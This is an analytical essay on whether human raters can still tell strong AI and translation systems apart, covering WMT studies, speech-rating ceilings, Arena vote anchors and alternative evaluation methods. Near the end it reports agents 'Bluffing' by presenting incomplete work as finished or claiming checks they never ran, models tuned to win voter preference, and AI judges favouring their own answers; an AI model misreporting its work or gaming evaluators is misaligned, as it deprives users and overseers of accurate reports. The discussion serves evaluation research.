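Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, and WMT's own crowd had ranked it last of the nine it scored. Narayanan compares this study with SummEval, where differences between systems explained no more of the variance in the crowd's ratings than would be expected by chance.

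The crowd's scores bunched together in both language pairs, but only one ranking was badly wrong. For English to German, the crowd's scores spanned a quarter of the professionals' range, yet the crowd ranked the translations in nearly the same order. Bunched scores are a reason to check the ranking against another panel, but they don't show that raters have stopped noticing differences.

Most of the improvement in the rankings seems to have come from changing the raters. Professionals who used the simple 0–6 scale ranked the systems in almost the same order as those who marked errors, though they also gave three ratings per passage and the crowd gave only one. Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking is needed to separate close systems. They cite two Chinese–English systems that were 0.04 apart on the scale and 0.29 apart in penalty points. But the units are different, and each gap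 is about a tenth of the full range on its own scale, so this example doesn't show that error marking is more sensitive.

Some raters also seem to have rewarded literal wording rather than quality. Linguists had deliberately reworded one German translation as much as possible. WMT's raters for this language pair, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten. The crowd workers ranked it fifth, and the professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

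Professional error marking is expensive. In simulations, closely reproducing the full ranking took about 950 ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English.

### What WMT uses now, and whether professionals have a limit too

WMT has since moved to error span annotation, in which raters mark major and minor errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", also one lesson of the parity dispute.

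WMT (2026) plans a contrastive evaluation this year, in which raters see several translations of the same document together. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Contrastive ESA*, with professional translators rating English–Japanese texts. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two translators' scores for the same passage from 20 points to 17. The human translation averaged 81.3, below Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.2) and the translation system Algharb (82.6). With only 97 passages and that much disagreement, gaps of one or two points could easily be noise.

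Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found that WMT's annotators may be working too fast. They re-evaluated eight English–Russian translations from WMT 2024, seven by machines and one by a human, and counted how many statistically distinct groups each panel's ratings sorted them into.

| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Groups by overall score | Groups by errors marked |
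|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.7 | 7 | 8 |

The WMT annotators' overall scores put seven of the eight translations in one group, but counting the errors they had already marked separated four groups without any new raters. The slower panels separated more, so 34 seconds per passage was not enough to show what people can perceive. The study can't separate the effects of time and skill, and the linguists also used a more detailed rating method. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, although the linguists ranked it fifth.

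The panel that marks more errors is not necessarily more accurate, either. The linguists marked 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators marked, and the in-house evaluators marked 52% of the errors that the linguists marked. Without an answer key, we can't tell how many of the remaining marks were real errors that the other panel missed. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the quality of the annotations objectively. Careful professionals can still tell these systems apart, but it is becoming harder to check whether they are right.

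The linguists gave the human translation and the best machine translation almost identical overall scores, about 83.9 each. The machine's lead on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) had offset the human's lead on fluency (87.1 to 84.1).

### How opinion scores hide differences between voices

The traditional measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score, which is the average of listeners' ratings of a clip on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Once most listeners give a voice a 5, a better voice can't score much higher.

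To see how much this can hide, suppose every listener rates a voice either 4 or 5, and gives a 5 when their impression of it passes a certain level. In both rows below, the better voice leads by a d′ of 0.44, so it would win 62% of direct comparisons. The vote counts are the numbers needed for 90% power.

| Listeners who give a 5 | Mean opinion scores | Ratings needed for each voice | Direct comparisons needed |
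|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 4.80 and 4.90 | 260 | 180 |
| 97.7% and 99.3% | 4.98 and 4.99 | 1,300 | 180 |

Listeners hear an equally large difference in both rows, but most of it is lost on the scale in the second. This is a scale ceiling rather than a judge ceiling. The first sign would be scores bunched near 5. Raw agreement would be misleadingly high, at about 96%, because almost every score is a 5. There would be no tie rates, since nobody compares two clips.

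In Freitag and colleagues' study, professionals spread their scores much further than the crowd did on the same scale, so the scale can't have been the main reason the crowd's scores bunched together. Speech evaluators could run a similar check by having the same listeners both score clips and compare them directly.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) shows how well direct comparison can distinguish modern synthetic voices. The study collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven speech systems in ten Indian languages from 1,915 native speakers. For each pair, listeners could choose one of the clips or answer "both good" or "both bad".

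| System | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1,129 |
| Eleven Labs v3 | 1,056 |
| Sonic 3 | 1,051 |
| Bulbul v3 Beta | 1,022 |
| Speech 2.8 HD | 994 |
| GPT-4o-mini TTS | 943 |
| Indic F5 | 806 |

The leader's 72-point advantage over second place implies a win rate of about 60%. Only second and third place counted as tied. The published intervals range from ±2 to ±6 points, but they may be too narrow because the researchers resampled individual comparisons, not listeners. The researchers collected no opinion scores, so the study doesn't show how many of these gaps a five-point scale would have missed.

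After each overall choice, listeners also compared the clips on six specific qualities. These answers predicted the overall choice 86.1% of the time in languages the researchers had not used to build the prediction. Expressiveness and intelligibility mattered most. Background noise and deviations from the script mattered less, which the researchers attribute to most systems already doing well on both. The detailed questions couldn't influence the overall choice because it came first, but listeners may have adjusted their later answers to justify it, which would make the prediction look more accurate than it is.

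With all seven systems, about 100 listeners were enough to produce nearly the same ranking as the full study. Harder material didn't always separate the systems better, and several tied on tongue twisters.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A translator can check every sentence against the source text and see what the translation has left out. Many chatbot prompts have no original to compare the answer with. If someone asks how to tell a friend bad news, for example, good answers can differ completely. Raters can still mark a false statement, but they may not notice that the best piece of advice is missing.

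Arena voting already includes some of the remedies. Voters see whole answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so they usually have the context that translation raters lacked when they judged single sentences. They also compare answers directly, so a crowded five-point scale can't explain why two chatbots tie. A fluent speaker is well qualified to judge whether a voice sounds natural, but needs other knowledge to judge whether a proof is correct.

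Translation researchers also had a professional translation that they could reasonably expect to be better than the machine's, so an even score was suspicious. That benchmark is becoming less useful in their own field. WMT planned to have no human reference translation for many of this year's language pairs. According to WMT's (2026) instructions for a related task on automatic scoring, any references will be machine translations that people have corrected or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed.

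## Following raters' discriminative power over time

If raters can no longer tell the best models apart, they once could. Checking this takes repeated measurements, most obviously of the gap between the leading models' scores. That gap can shrink because the models have become more alike or because raters respond less to the same differences, and votes on the newest models can't show which has happened.

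### Why bunched scores are ambiguous

We can add the raters to the Bradley–Terry model by writing

logit p = a·(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first model wins, θ₁ and θ₂ are the quality of the two models, and a is how strongly raters respond to each unit of quality. One unit of logit p is about 174 Arena points. If a is 1 and the models differ in quality by 0.5, the better one wins 62% of decisive votes. It also wins 62% if a is 0.5 and they differ by 1. More votes therefore give a more precise estimate of a(θ₁ − θ₂), but they can't determine a or θ₁ − θ₂ separately.

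Researchers who model judges usually fix the scale by convention. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting AI rankings, sets the sensitivity of one reference judge to 1 and measures the other judges against it. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) sets the variance of quality to 1. That works within a single study, but an evaluator who set the variance to 1 every year would mistake convergence among the models for a decline in the raters' ability to tell them apart.

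Long series don't automatically solve the problem. *CurveShift* (2026) compared older and newer AI agents on easy and hard tasks. It tried to estimate both how sharply hard tasks separate strong agents from weak ones and how much extra advantage newer agents have on those tasks. Many pairs of values for these two quantities fitted the results almost equally well.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compares scores over time by holding one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. This fixes the level of the scale but not the distances between scores, although LMArena writes that it makes scores from different periods comparable. If raters became 40% less sensitive, a model that used to score 400 points above Mixtral would score only 240 points above it in new votes.

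### How anchor pairs separate the two causes

An anchor pair is a fixed pair of models or answers that raters judge again at intervals. The quality gap between the two stays the same, so any change in the logit of their win rate must come from the raters or the voting conditions. Dividing the new logit by the old one cancels the gap and gives the ratio of the new discriminative power, a, to the old.

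Suppose the anchor pair had a logit of 1.0 last year, meaning the better answer won 73% of decisive votes. Last year's top two models had a logit of 0.30 and this year's have 0.15, so the lead has halved from 52 Arena points to 26.

| Anchor pair's logit this year | Better anchor's vote share | Raters' sensitivity compared with last year | Top models' gap in last year's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 100% | 0.15 |
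| 0.6 | 65% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 0.30 |

In the first row, the raters haven't changed, so the models have probably converged. In the second, the raters' sensitivity has dropped by 40%, which accounts for most of the lost margin. In the third, the gap between the models hasn't changed.

At 5% significance and 90% power, detecting a drop in the logit from 1.0 to 0.6 takes about 620 decisive votes in each round. Detecting a drop from 1.0 to 0.8 takes about 2,600 in each round.

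LMSYS ran a similar check in 2023. The March version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,201 and the June version only 1,152, but the site had retired the March version when the June one arrived, so the voters or their prompts might have changed between the two. LMSYS brought the March version back, collected 1,000 new votes, and reported that its win rates were holding up. This is evidence against a large change in the voters, though 1,000 votes spread over many opponents were too few to detect a modest one.

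Storing the models' answers is safer than continuing to run the models. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models whose versions were supposed to be fixed and found that only eight had a stable answer length over time, after allowing for prompt length and language. A company may change a model's instructions or settings without changing its name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* also notes that arena prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models, so following the same pair of live models doesn't keep the task fixed. Storing both prompts and answers keeps the competitors and the task fixed, but people then have to judge answers to questions they didn't write.

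### Why old anchors can mislead

An old pair of models can give a steady logit for years even as raters lose the ability to judge the best models. Anyone can see that a 2023 chatbot has misunderstood a question, and people will probably still see it in 2030. But this is weak evidence that they can spot a flawed step in a research-level proof, since their sensitivity may depend on how good both answers are. Evaluators therefore need a strong anchor pair as well as an old one.

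| Old anchor | Strong anchor | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Raters haven't changed, and any narrowing at the top comes from the models |
| Steady | Falls | Raters have become worse at judging strong answers |
| Falls | Falls | Something affects every vote, such as careless new voters or a redesigned page |

One way to make a strong anchor is to run a new model at low and high reasoning effort, so that it uses less or more computation to think before it answers. But the gap between the two scores has to be large enough to track. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 points with high effort and 1,496 without that setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,501 and 1,494. With a seven-point gap, detecting a 20% drop in sensitivity would take about 1.3 million decisive votes in each round.

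A small gap on the first measurement is also ambiguous, because extra reasoning may hardly matter in everyday chat, or it may produce better answers that voters don't recognise. The evaluator should therefore choose difficult prompts on which an independent check shows that the high-effort answer is clearly better. If raters choose that answer only half the time from the start, the evaluator can't use the pair to detect a later decline, but has already learned that raters don't recognise the better answers on these prompts.

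*Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores implied, compared with votes between unrelated models. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The paper's explanation is that closely related models share most of their quirks, so raters compare them on the few details that differ.

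The pair can still show a change over time as long as the extra decisiveness stays constant, but it would overstate how well raters can separate models from different companies. Versions of one model also tied more often (44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models), so getting 2,600 decisive votes would take about 4,600 votes instead of 4,000.

### The one published series on unchanged models

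Chen and colleagues have published the closest thing to an anchor study of Arena. They tracked how verdicts on each of 2,231 pairs of fixed-version models changed, using 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

| Verdict on the same pair | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.05 (not significant) |
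| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Voters rejected both answers more and more often, but they picked the stronger model about as reliably at the end of a seven-month period in 2024 as at the start. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval leaves room for this share to have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over those months. If we treat the average as a single pair, this interval rules out a change in sensitivity of more than about 13% in either direction.

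The results for 2023 are less reassuring. The stronger model's share fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. I estimate roughly that it started near 72% and settled near 67%, which would mean raters lost about a quarter of their sensitivity. However, only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the earliest cover a small set of models, so the drop could easily be an artefact of which models were available.

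The steady share in 2024 could also hide a decline in voters' sensitivity. As voters pressed "both are bad" more often, they cast fewer decisive votes. If the missing votes were mostly those with the faintest preferences, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would have risen, which could have offset the decline. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable, which would avoid this problem.

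Chen and colleagues also showed that fixed pairs can be used to remove drift shared across models. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, as if nearly all had become worse. The average rise was 1.40 points a month, but only 0.19 after the researchers subtracted the monthly changes in pairs that didn't include the model in question.

All of these models would be old anchors today. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the strongest in the data, now ranks 236th. The study is good evidence that voters could still tell the models of 2024 apart, but it can't show whether they can do the same for the leading models of 2026.

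### What Arena's public data can show

In April 2026, Arena released every leaderboard it had published, covering ten arenas and almost three years. Each entry has a date and a category, and four of the arenas, including text, have scores both with and without a correction for style. These data are enough to follow the gaps between models over time. But the release contains scores rather than individual votes, so readers can't use it to calculate how often voters called a tie.

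Researchers need the individual votes to do that. LMArena released about 140,000 conversations in July 2025, collected from 17 April to 25 July. Each record includes both answers, the verdict (with ties and "both are bad" kept separate), the prompt's categories and the vote's position within a session. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* counts 135,634 votes on 53 models in this release, an average of fewer than 100 per pair, which is too few to follow most pairs individually. Arena says it publishes only a fraction of its data.

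The best-documented trend is the narrowing gap between companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models of the four leading companies were about 97 points apart in the previous year's report but only 22 points apart by March 2026, ranging from Anthropic's 1,503 to OpenAI's 1,481.

That gap has since widened. On 22 November, Google led with 1,527. Google, Meta and Anthropic had all of the top 15 places, so the fourth company's best model scored at most 1,493, and at least the 1,481 of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The four-company gap was therefore between 34 and 46 points, assuming that both leaderboards use the same style correction. That seems likely because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on each.

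| Measure | Published history | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the four leading companies | 97 points, then 22 in March 2026 | 34–46 points (November 2026) |
| Gap between first and tenth place | No published series | 26 points (November 2026) |
| Leader's rank spread, the range of places it could hold | No published series | 1–3 (November 2026) |
| Tie rate on fixed pairs | No clear trend, May 2023 to August 2024 | None |
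| Raters' sensitivity on fixed pairs | No clear change in 2024 | None |

No published series covers tie rates or sensitivity after August 2024. The wider gap since March is some evidence that voters still respond to differences between the top models, but those differences could be in style.

Comparing old scores with current ones can also introduce errors. Stanford HAI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 1,322 for May 2023, but the model scores at most 1,305 on the current leaderboard. That difference of at least 17 points is most of the gap between today's first and tenth models.

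### What else moves the numbers

Prompts change over time, and so do the methods for classifying them. LMArena found more coding prompts, more hard prompts, and many fewer instruction-following prompts in its 2025 data than before. Most of the drop in instruction-following prompts came from replacing the AI model that classifies them. The old classifier caught 88.6% of these prompts, but only 56.6% of the prompts it flagged were correct. The new one caught 69.8%, and 88.6% of the prompts it flagged were correct. At those rates, changing the classifier would alone cut the category roughly in half.

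The pool of voters also changes. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who arrived later were more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. But individual voters also became harsher over time, so turnover explains only part of the trend. Sudden influxes of voters can have a large effect. In August 2024, daily traffic rose by nearly a third and the share of "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by almost nine points.

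Redesigning the website can change the rating task. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models answering. LMArena found that about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better when the earlier answers had also come from a Gemini model.

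Another change makes tie rates hard to compare. The ordinary chats that Arena converts into contests produce only decisive votes, because Arena discards the contest if the user skips the choice. If a quarter of all votes came from these chats, a 20% tie rate among the other votes would become 15% overall. Arena has also been retrospectively adding such votes from March to May 2026, so a series downloaded in April may differ from the same series downloaded in July.

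The rules for choosing and weighting contests can affect how clearly scores separate models, even when raters vote the same way. When Arena reduced the weight of frequent matchups in July 2025, the confidence intervals widened and more models tied in rank. Someone watching only the rank spreads could have mistaken this for a decline in the raters' ability to tell models apart. Singh and colleagues found that proprietary models appeared in more contests than open ones, which affects how precisely each score is known.

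Style control, Arena's name for its correction for length and formatting, adds a second term to the equation for votes:

logit p = a·(θ₁ − θ₂) + b·(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ describe the style of the two answers and b is how much voters reward it. Turning the correction on or off partway through a series changes the scores, so the evaluator should use one version throughout. The value of b is also worth tracking. If the logit of a strong anchor pair fell while b stayed the same, style would be deciding a larger share of votes. LMArena describes its style coefficients as fairly stable over time, so there is no sign there of voters becoming more easily swayed by formatting.

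Finally, companies can train models to suit the voters. Arena (2026) reports that training on five million of its own votes lifted one image model to second place on its live leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the high-ranking Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". If every company does this, the leading models may converge on what voters like while still differing in accuracy. A steady anchor pair would correctly show that the raters hadn't changed, but the models would have converged only in perceived quality.

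### A monitoring schedule with fixed alarm levels

An arena could run these checks with a small share of its votes. Arena had 9,191,536 text votes on 18 November 2026 and gained 50,263 over the next four days, about 12,600 a day. At that rate, a strong anchor pair that needs 4,600 votes a quarter would use about 0.4% of the quarter's votes.

The evaluator would start with one old anchor and one strong anchor, each a set of a few hundred stored prompts and answers. Both should have a logit near 1.0, because tracking a much smaller gap takes far more votes. Each quarter, at least 2,600 people would each cast one decisive vote on each anchor, in random order and with the same buttons. The evaluator would also record the four kinds of vote, the mix of prompts, the source of each vote and every change to the website.

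With that many votes, a measured fall of more than 12% from the first round is statistically significant, and a true fall of 20% will produce a measured fall that large about nine times in ten. The alarm levels could then be as follows.

| Measurement | Alarm level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strong anchor's logit | 12% below the first round | Repeat within a month with new raters |
| Strong anchor's logit | Still 12% below on the repeat, or 40% below at any time | Stop reading close scores at the top as a sign of equal models, and test raters on new known-answer pairs |
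| Old anchor's logit | 12% below the first round | Look for a cause that affects every vote, such as a redesign or a new group of voters |
| Gap between first and tenth place | Falls by half while both anchors hold steady | Check whether the models have also converged on accuracy |
| Ties or "both are bad" votes on the anchors | Either moves by 5 points | Re-estimate the tie threshold before comparing tie rates |
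| Any major category of prompts | Moves by 5 points | Check the classifier, then recalculate the scores with the original mix |

Fixing the levels in advance matters because some measurement will always be changing. Even if raters never change, two anchors checked every quarter for three years have about a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent. Repeating the measurement removes most false alarms.

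The 12% level may still be too strict. When Chen and colleagues allowed for shocks that affect all votes in the same week, the margin of error for their main trend more than doubled. The evaluator should therefore spread each round over the whole quarter and use the first year to measure how much the anchors vary when nothing obvious has changed. If they vary more than expected, the evaluator should raise the level before the second year begins.

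Even a strong anchor will eventually become outdated. Once a year, the evaluator should add a new pair of answers from the latest models, have someone independently check which is better, and run the new pair alongside the previous one for at least two quarters. If the old pair's logit stays steady during the overlap, the new pair's logit in those quarters can serve as its starting value.

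## Reaching a verdict and choosing what to use instead

Each measurement so far rules out only some explanations for a roughly even split in the crowd's votes. To reach a verdict, the evaluator has to find the explanation that fits all the measurements. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Reading | The models are equal | Too few votes | Raters can't tell | Raters reward something else |
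|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (90% interval) | Within ±0.02 | Includes 0 but extends past ±0.02 | Within ±0.02 | Within ±0.02 |
| Sensitivity (d′) on a strong anchor pair | Steady | Steady | Falling, or near 0 from the start | Can be steady |
| Agreement between two raters | Any level | Any level | Near chance | Usually above chance |
| System variance share (η²) across many models | Low for crowd and experts | Too uncertain to use | Low for the crowd, higher for experts | Crowd and experts favour different models |
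| Accuracy on known-answer pairs | Well above 50% | Well above 50% | Near 50% | High if the better answer has the feature raters like, low if it doesn't |
| Expert–crowd gap | None | None, or uncertain | Experts favour one model | Experts favour one model |

The margin is a sensible first check because it requires nothing extra and can rule out a shortage of votes. After that, the verdict depends mostly on the last two rows. If raters do well on known-answer pairs as hard as the real ones, and experts also split evenly, the models are probably equal on these prompts. If experts favour one model and the crowd does little better than chance on the known-answer pairs, the raters are at fault. If the experts fail the known-answer test too, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the answers.

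### A worked case

Suppose an arena's operators want to know whether model A or model B answers hard tax questions better. They store both models' answers to 4,000 questions and show each pair to two visitors. Other visitors judge known-answer pairs, and a panel of tax accountants judges some pairs of each kind. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Raw count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors' votes | A 2,730, B 2,670, tie 1,600, both bad 1,000 | A wins 50.6% of decisive votes |
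| Two visitors choose the same winner | 1,147 of 1,850 pairs | 62.0% |
| Visitors correct on known-answer pairs | 636 of 1,200 votes | 53.0% |
| Accountants correct on known-answer pairs | 168 of 200 votes | 84.0% |
| Accountants' decisive votes for A on the stored answers | 192 of 300 votes | 64.0% |

There are enough votes. The 90% interval for A's share, widened slightly because votes on the same pair are correlated, runs from 49.3% to 51.8%. That is within the 48% to 52% limits, so the votes are practically even. Excluding the "both bad" votes, the tie formulas give a d′ of 0.02 and a tie threshold of 0.41. With only two models, η² adds nothing to the margin. This is the first round, so there is no anchor pair to compare with an earlier round.

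The 62% agreement rate doesn't fit with the other figures. Visitors who saw no difference between the answers would agree 50% of the time, so these visitors must be responding to something. Perhaps A is better on some kinds of tax question and B on others, in which case the models could be equal overall and the visitors could be good judges.

The known-answer pairs suggest a different reason, which is that visitors responded more to length than to errors. The arena built each pair from two correct answers of different lengths and planted an error in one. Visitors chose the correct answer in 456 of 600 votes (76%) when it was the longer one, but in only 180 of 600 (30%) when it was the shorter one. This gives a d′ of 0.13 for the error and 0.87 for length. The accountants were right 88% of the time when the correct answer was longer and 80% when it was shorter, which gives a d′ of 1.4 for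 the error.

In the original votes, the longer answer won 4,023 of the 5,400 decisive ones, or 74.5%. Two visitors who each chose the longer answer that often, and were otherwise guessing, would agree 62% of the time, so length can explain all of the agreement. It can also explain the even split, because A wrote the longer answer in 51% of the pairs, which by itself would give it about 50.5% of the votes.

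The arena had asked visitors to mark any mistakes after voting, and they marked the planted error only 11% of the time. So visitors mostly can't see the errors in these answers, rather than seeing them and not minding. They vote for length instead, which means both kinds of rater failure apply. The best estimate of A's win rate on hard tax questions is the accountants' 64%, with a 95% interval of about 59–69%. The arena should still ask the accountants which fault decided each vote, in case they just like A's layout.

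### Matching the remedy to the cause

Collecting more votes would not have helped this arena. Other remedies might, but each introduces an error of its own.

| Replacement | When it can restore separation | Main cost | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | The models are equal only on easy prompts | Writing and checking the prompts | Scores stop describing everyday use |
| Paid experts | The crowd can't tell, but experts can | Hours of skilled work | Experts' tastes and narrow knowledge |
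| Raters with AI help | Raters need help finding errors | Building and testing the assistant | Raters repeat the assistant's mistakes |
| Rubrics and checked facts | Raters reward style over accuracy | Checking each point | Qualities missing from the list don't count |
| Longer use and task outcomes | Errors show up when people use the answer | Many long sessions | Failures that nobody notices count as successes |
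| AI judges | There are too few votes | Low | Bias towards their own answers, and towards order and format |

### Harder prompts and paid experts

*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for prompts hard enough to separate strong models. It compares research agents, which search the web and write reports. An AI examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, collects linked web pages on a current topic and writes a question that requires several steps of deduction and facts from several pages. It then checks both agents' answers against a list of points drawn from those pages. The next question is harder if both agents do well and easier if both fail. If one wins narrowly, the examiner focuses on what the loser got wrong. The contest ends when one agent is clearly ahead or the rounds run out.

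The scores of six agents spanned 76 points on Arena's search leaderboard and 163 points in DR-Arena. Two of them, o3 and Grok 4, were one point apart with human voters and 83 apart with DR-Arena's examiner. Some of the extra spread probably comes from follow-up questions that target the loser's weakness, which can exaggerate a small difference. Each agent also took part in only about 120 contests, so the margin of error is very roughly 60 points either way.

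The two rankings matched except that two neighbouring agents swapped places, and Gao and colleagues treat this as validation. But four of the agents were within 12 points of each other on the human leaderboard, so their order there may have been partly luck. The swap put Claude Opus 4.1 below Perplexity's agent. Gao and colleagues suggest that the examiner penalised invented numbers that human voters had overlooked because Claude wrote well, which would mean the examiner was most useful where it disagreed with the voters.

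Harder prompts alone would make judging even harder for raters who are already near the limit of what they can judge. Those raters need an answer key or an expert, and expert judgments take a lot of time. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers judged each group of five prompts, each spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes discussing disagreements in pairs. The 45 prompts took about 90 hours of work and produced 92 pairs of proposals for the final test.

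Even then, the experts often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues report 68% agreement after discussion, but this counts only the preferences about which researchers felt strongly confident, fewer than a fifth of the total. Across all preferences, agreement after discussion was 49%, so there is no sign that discussion alone helped. An evaluator who pays for experts should expect to discard many of their verdicts on questions like these.

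Arena's expert category is a cheaper compromise, although it changes the prompts and the voters together.

### Giving ordinary raters AI help

An AI assistant might help ordinary raters find errors they would otherwise miss. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66 law students, who checked whether court cases met a set of legal requirements. Students with an assistant that cited the case documents were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where students with the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors.

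A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters across eight sets of safety-related tasks. With assistance, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. For example, suppose a rater is right 70% of the time alone and the AI is right 85% of the time. If the rater copies the AI, they become 15 percentage points more accurate but correct none of its mistakes.

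What the assistant displays seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helped people check facts in AI answers more accurately, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of combining human and AI ratings on a wider range of tasks, and on average the combinations improved little on the better of the two.

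Raters could also hear arguments before they decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares debate with several alternatives, including small-group discussion. Its title states the main finding, but the design called for only 20 participants in each of ten groups, enough to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

If an arena gave every voter the same assistant, its mistakes would push thousands of votes in the same direction, and collecting more votes would not average those mistakes out. The evaluator should therefore include known-answer pairs on which the assistant is wrong. If unaided raters choose the better answer in 55% of these pairs and aided raters in 35%, the assistant is overriding good judgments, however much it improves accuracy elsewhere.

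Checking facts avoids this reliance on voters, as with Arena's optional factuality weighting and DR-Arena's lists of required points. Both work best when someone can specify in advance what a good answer must get right, which is easier for a tax calculation than for advice about a friendship.

### Recording whether the work succeeded

Raters may be more likely to notice that an answer is wrong if they have to use it than if they spend a minute comparing it with another. *Computer Agent Arena* had people compare AI agents on whole computer tasks, and found that correctness was the main influence on their preferences. But longer tasks mean fewer votes, and the study collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, or about 33 for each pair.

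Arena went further in June 2026 with Agent Arena, which doesn't use pairwise votes at all. A user gives an agent a real job, such as fixing a program, and the site randomly chooses the model that runs the agent. Arena then measures five things:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbers their complaints
- whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it
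- how many attempts the agent needs to recover from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

For each measure, a model's effect is its average result minus the average across all models:

effect of model m = E[Y | m] − (1/K) Σ_k E[Y | k]

Here Y is the outcome, K is the number of models, and E[Y | m] is the average outcome when model m runs the agent. The headline score averages the effects on all five measures. Because the site assigns models at random, no model systematically gets the easy jobs. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 72% takes roughly 11,000 rated tasks per model. The site had 160,480 tasks in one week, so this is feasible if enough users press the buttons.

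Even with random assignment, a judge ceiling can affect the first three measures, because they depend on what the user notices. Arena uses the term "Bluffing" for agents that present incomplete work as finished, and a user who believes such an agent will approve the result. In October, Arena reported from 90,000 agent sessions that even frontier models sometimes claim to have made checks they never performed.

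Two of the measures also cover only sessions with errors. If a strong model fails only on the hardest jobs, its mistakes will be harder to fix, and it may score worse on recovery than a weak model that makes many trivial mistakes. Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison across all sessions, but not across only those with errors. Arena revised its measures on 18 November, so these criticisms apply to the June version.

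For software, AI agents can do the testing. In November 2026, Arena described Interaction-as-a-Judge, in which agents evaluate an application by operating it. An agent can click a "save" button and find that it does nothing, which a screenshot can't show. Arena reports an improvement from 55.4% to 75.5% in inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model produces its answer. It also trained a model using only rewards from these interactions, for a gain of 50 Arena points, equivalent to a win rate of about 57%. Voters could therefore appreciate the improvements, but the gain doesn't show whether the agents also catch faults that voters miss.

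The safest outcomes to measure are those that don't require anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes a hidden set of tests or a tax calculation gives the right total. Even these results depend on more than the model. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and the software that runs them, and found that the choice of software could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

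### Letting AI models judge

An evaluator who is short of votes can get as many from AI judges as the budget allows, but it is much less clear that these judges can recognise the better of two frontier answers.

In September 2026, Arena found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model acting as judge would choose them 68% of the time, which is enough to reverse a close contest. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, warn that researchers studying this bias often confuse it with real differences in quality. They used expert annotations of more than 5,000 items to separate the two for nine AI judges, and also tested for bias towards models from the same family.

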